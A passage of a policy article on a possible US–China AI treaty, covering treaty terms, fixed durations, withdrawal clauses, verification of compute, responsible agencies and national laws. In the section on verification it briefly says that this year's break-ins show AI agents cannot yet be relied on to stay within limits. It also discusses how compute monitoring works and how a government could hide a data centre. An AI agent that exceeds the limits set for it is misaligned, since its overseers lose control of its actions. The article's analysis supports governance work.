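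Other articles would be harder to negotiate. The draft restricts research that would lead to more capable general models, and it gives a government 24 hours to open a suspected site to inspectors. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they expect governments to split its contents among several agreements.

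The thresholds in a draft treaty can go out of date during negotiations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued through four years of negotiation, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end would produce a model as capable as one that took about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Their draft therefore lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change can last up to 30 days without the council's approval.

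The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require less at the start. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable. Negotiators would avoid an argument over a fixed ban, but the treaty would depend on tests that are not yet reliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and the British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

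Negotiators would also have to decide what a bad test result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's point that a model that can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Other researchers want developers to bear the burden of proving that their models are safe. The United States and China could easily spend a long time deciding who bears that burden, because it determines whether a model is treated as safe when the evidence is unclear.

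### Treaties that expire

A state gives up less by accepting poor terms for five years than by accepting them permanently. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested whether limiting an agreement's duration shortens negotiations, using a random sample of agreements on different subjects. Agreements with no fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or a short expected life. The result supports Fearon's argument that states hold out longer when they expect a deal to last.

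The earlier bargaining example shows how the effect could work. The better terms were worth 40 to a state if they lasted for ever, each state lost 1 a year by waiting, and the expected delay was 20 years. If the treaty instead lasts five years and the two states then bargain again, the better terms are worth only 4 × (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.1, or about 15.7. Each state concedes at a rate of 1/15.7, or 6.4 percent a year, and the expected delay falls to about eight years. With a ten-year term, it would be about 13 years.

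The drawback of this saving is that the contest starts again whenever the treaty expires. With five-year terms and eight-year delays, the two states would spend more time in the legal gap than under a treaty. They could keep the old treaty in force during the new talks, but the side that the old treaty favors would then have no reason to hurry.

Governments may also choose fixed terms for agreements that were easier to begin with, which would exaggerate the measured effect. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) provides some evidence against this. It found that states use fixed terms more when the future is uncertain, and uncertain subjects are not usually easy to negotiate. AI is an uncertain subject, so a fixed term would suit a treaty on it.

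A party may also want to leave early. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. If negotiators leave the clause out to save time, governments may therefore bargain harder over everything else.

Under Finke's plan for a limit with a fixed first period, a party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the parties would want to be free to respond before the outsider overtook them. Most treaties require longer notice, and four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and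 Nau.

Scher and colleagues want a treaty of unlimited duration that a state could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large chip clusters. Their clause protects the countries that stay, whereas Finke's protects a party that feels threatened by an outsider. Finke's would be easier to sign, but a government could build a data centre during the notice period and begin training on the day it ended. Finke also sees a problem with any expiry date, because developers who expected the treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press for its end.

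### Building the means to check

Verification is likely to be the slowest part, because treaty wording can do little to speed it up. Inspectors would have to find the chips, determine what each large cluster was computing, and watch for banned research. Some of this is possible now.

| What inspectors would check | What they could use now | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, heat, power lines | Access to see what is inside |
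| Smaller clusters | Owners' declarations, chip sales records | A full count of chips already sold |
| New chips | Records from a handful of manufacturers | A tracking system that rival governments trust |
| What the chips are computing | Inspectors on site all the time | Tamper-proof monitoring devices |
| Banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | A way to detect very small teams |

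Large data centres are the easiest to find because they use so much power. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, as much as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. A government could hide a data centre inside another kind of plant that uses a similar amount of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters.

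Telling a permitted use from a forbidden one is much harder, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Today's chips have no firmware that reports their location, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the chips' security would withstand a determined government. They would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access and develop tamper-resistant devices later.

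Scher and colleagues set out six stages, from joint declarations to a full treaty and beyond, but give no dates. Tests of methods for checking chip use come in the third stage, alongside talks on the limits. Guest found that richer countries took an average of 9.4 years to accept nuclear inspections, which is the nearest historical guide. AI inspections could come sooner if governments funded trials before the talks began, but those trials have to take place in real data centres.

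Governments may also refuse verification methods that work. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Leicht argues that researchers have made verification more technically feasible but not acceptable to suspicious governments, which increasingly treat their leading models as strategic assets.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments build their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a chosen treaty. Rivals would then have less need to watch how each agent was used. This could help with rules on cyberattacks, but it would not reveal a secret training run. Each side would also have to confirm that the other had built its agents this way, and this year's break-ins show that developers cannot yet rely on agents to stay within limits.

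### Who would do the work?

Neither government has an agency that could run such a system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, describes the problem on both sides as a gap between expertise and authority. In Washington, the testing institute CAISI knows the most about evaluating frontier models but cannot order a company to do anything. In April, the White House removed the institute's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations.

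The US Energy Department has more experience with secret testing. Since April 2024 it has tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society thinks these weapons risks might be an easier place to start than cybersecurity, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread.

China has several ministries and security agencies with an interest in AI, and a newer network of technical bodies, but no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. If the US and Chinese presidents agreed on a limit now, there would be no obvious pair of offices to apply it. The 2024 AI talks had the same weakness, since diplomats and White House staff ran them without support from a technical agency. Asia Society expects the present dialogue to take at least one to two years and to produce narrow measures instead of a single treaty.

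### National law first

A country could also regulate its own developers before it negotiates. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises an outline of a US law that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. Under this outline, companies would have to assess a powerful model's risks before training it or using it internally. The government could block models that failed independent tests, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

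Amodei wants this to be a minimum standard that US states could exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the law. He rejects a general pause, which he thinks would let authoritarian countries build powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders a bill against superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down is not enough.

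If the United States acted alone, it could keep up the waiting period only for a while. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If each wait delayed American companies by the full 60 to 90 days, and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would be gone within two to four generations of models. A national law could start the slowdown, but sustaining it would require a treaty.

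National law is not obviously quicker either. Amodei wrote in June that legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption, slightly longer than Guest's average for a multilateral treaty. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bipartisan US bill from July that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September the Speaker of the House said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

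A national law would still prepare the ground for a treaty, because it would create the offices, tests and legal powers that a treaty needs. Much of that work has barely begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for a federal law for being specific about overriding state laws but vague about measurement methods, thresholds and who would assess the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's audits but doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If American companies hesitate to give American evaluators full access, they will resist Chinese inspectors much more.

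National regulators could also coordinate without a treaty. Robert Trager (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) sees little hope at present that the two powers will accept binding rules on the pace of AI. He proposes an international body to set AI standards, modelled on the boards that oversee global finance. One of these, the Basel Committee, writes banking rules that have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. An AI version could start sooner than a treaty organisation, but a government could ignore any standard it disliked.

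### Would an early agreement last?

Leicht's main objection applies to every shortcut, because he doubts that governments should negotiate a broad treaty in advance at all. Governments are still discovering what AI can do, and their priorities change with each discovery. If talks began with deepfakes and jobs but ministers were worried about weapons by the end, they would have little reason to honour the early compromises. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical product regulation. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from officials, reopened what had been agreed, and almost abandoned the law.

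He expects governments to agree only after something has gone wrong, and then on one narrow danger at a time, as they did on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, though even that deal did not last.

The AI Act can also be used to answer Leicht. It survived, and late in the process legislators added the rules on general-purpose models that now let the European Commission demand access to frontier models. The early work gave them a draft to amend. But the EU can pass laws by majority vote, while a treaty between the United States and China would fail if either side changed its mind.

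Scher and colleagues answer that waiting makes the eventual treaty harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would need more intrusive checks. Chips would also have spread further, and governments might have built secret data centres. Early agreements can last for decades, as those on Antarctica and outer space have, although those treaties required states to give up much less.

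Events since Leicht wrote partly support him, because the incident channel between the United States and China was a narrow response to a specific shock. But his claim that smaller powers care less about AI than the leading ones do looks weaker now that 20 countries have signed the September call.

Both sides favour preparation. Leicht wants short, separate texts "in the drawer" that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting. Several early steps in Scher and colleagues' plan would suit this approach and could be drafted now, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and advance notice of very large training runs. Inspections need more lead time, because inspectors must try their methods to find out whether they work, and a crisis would leave no time for that.
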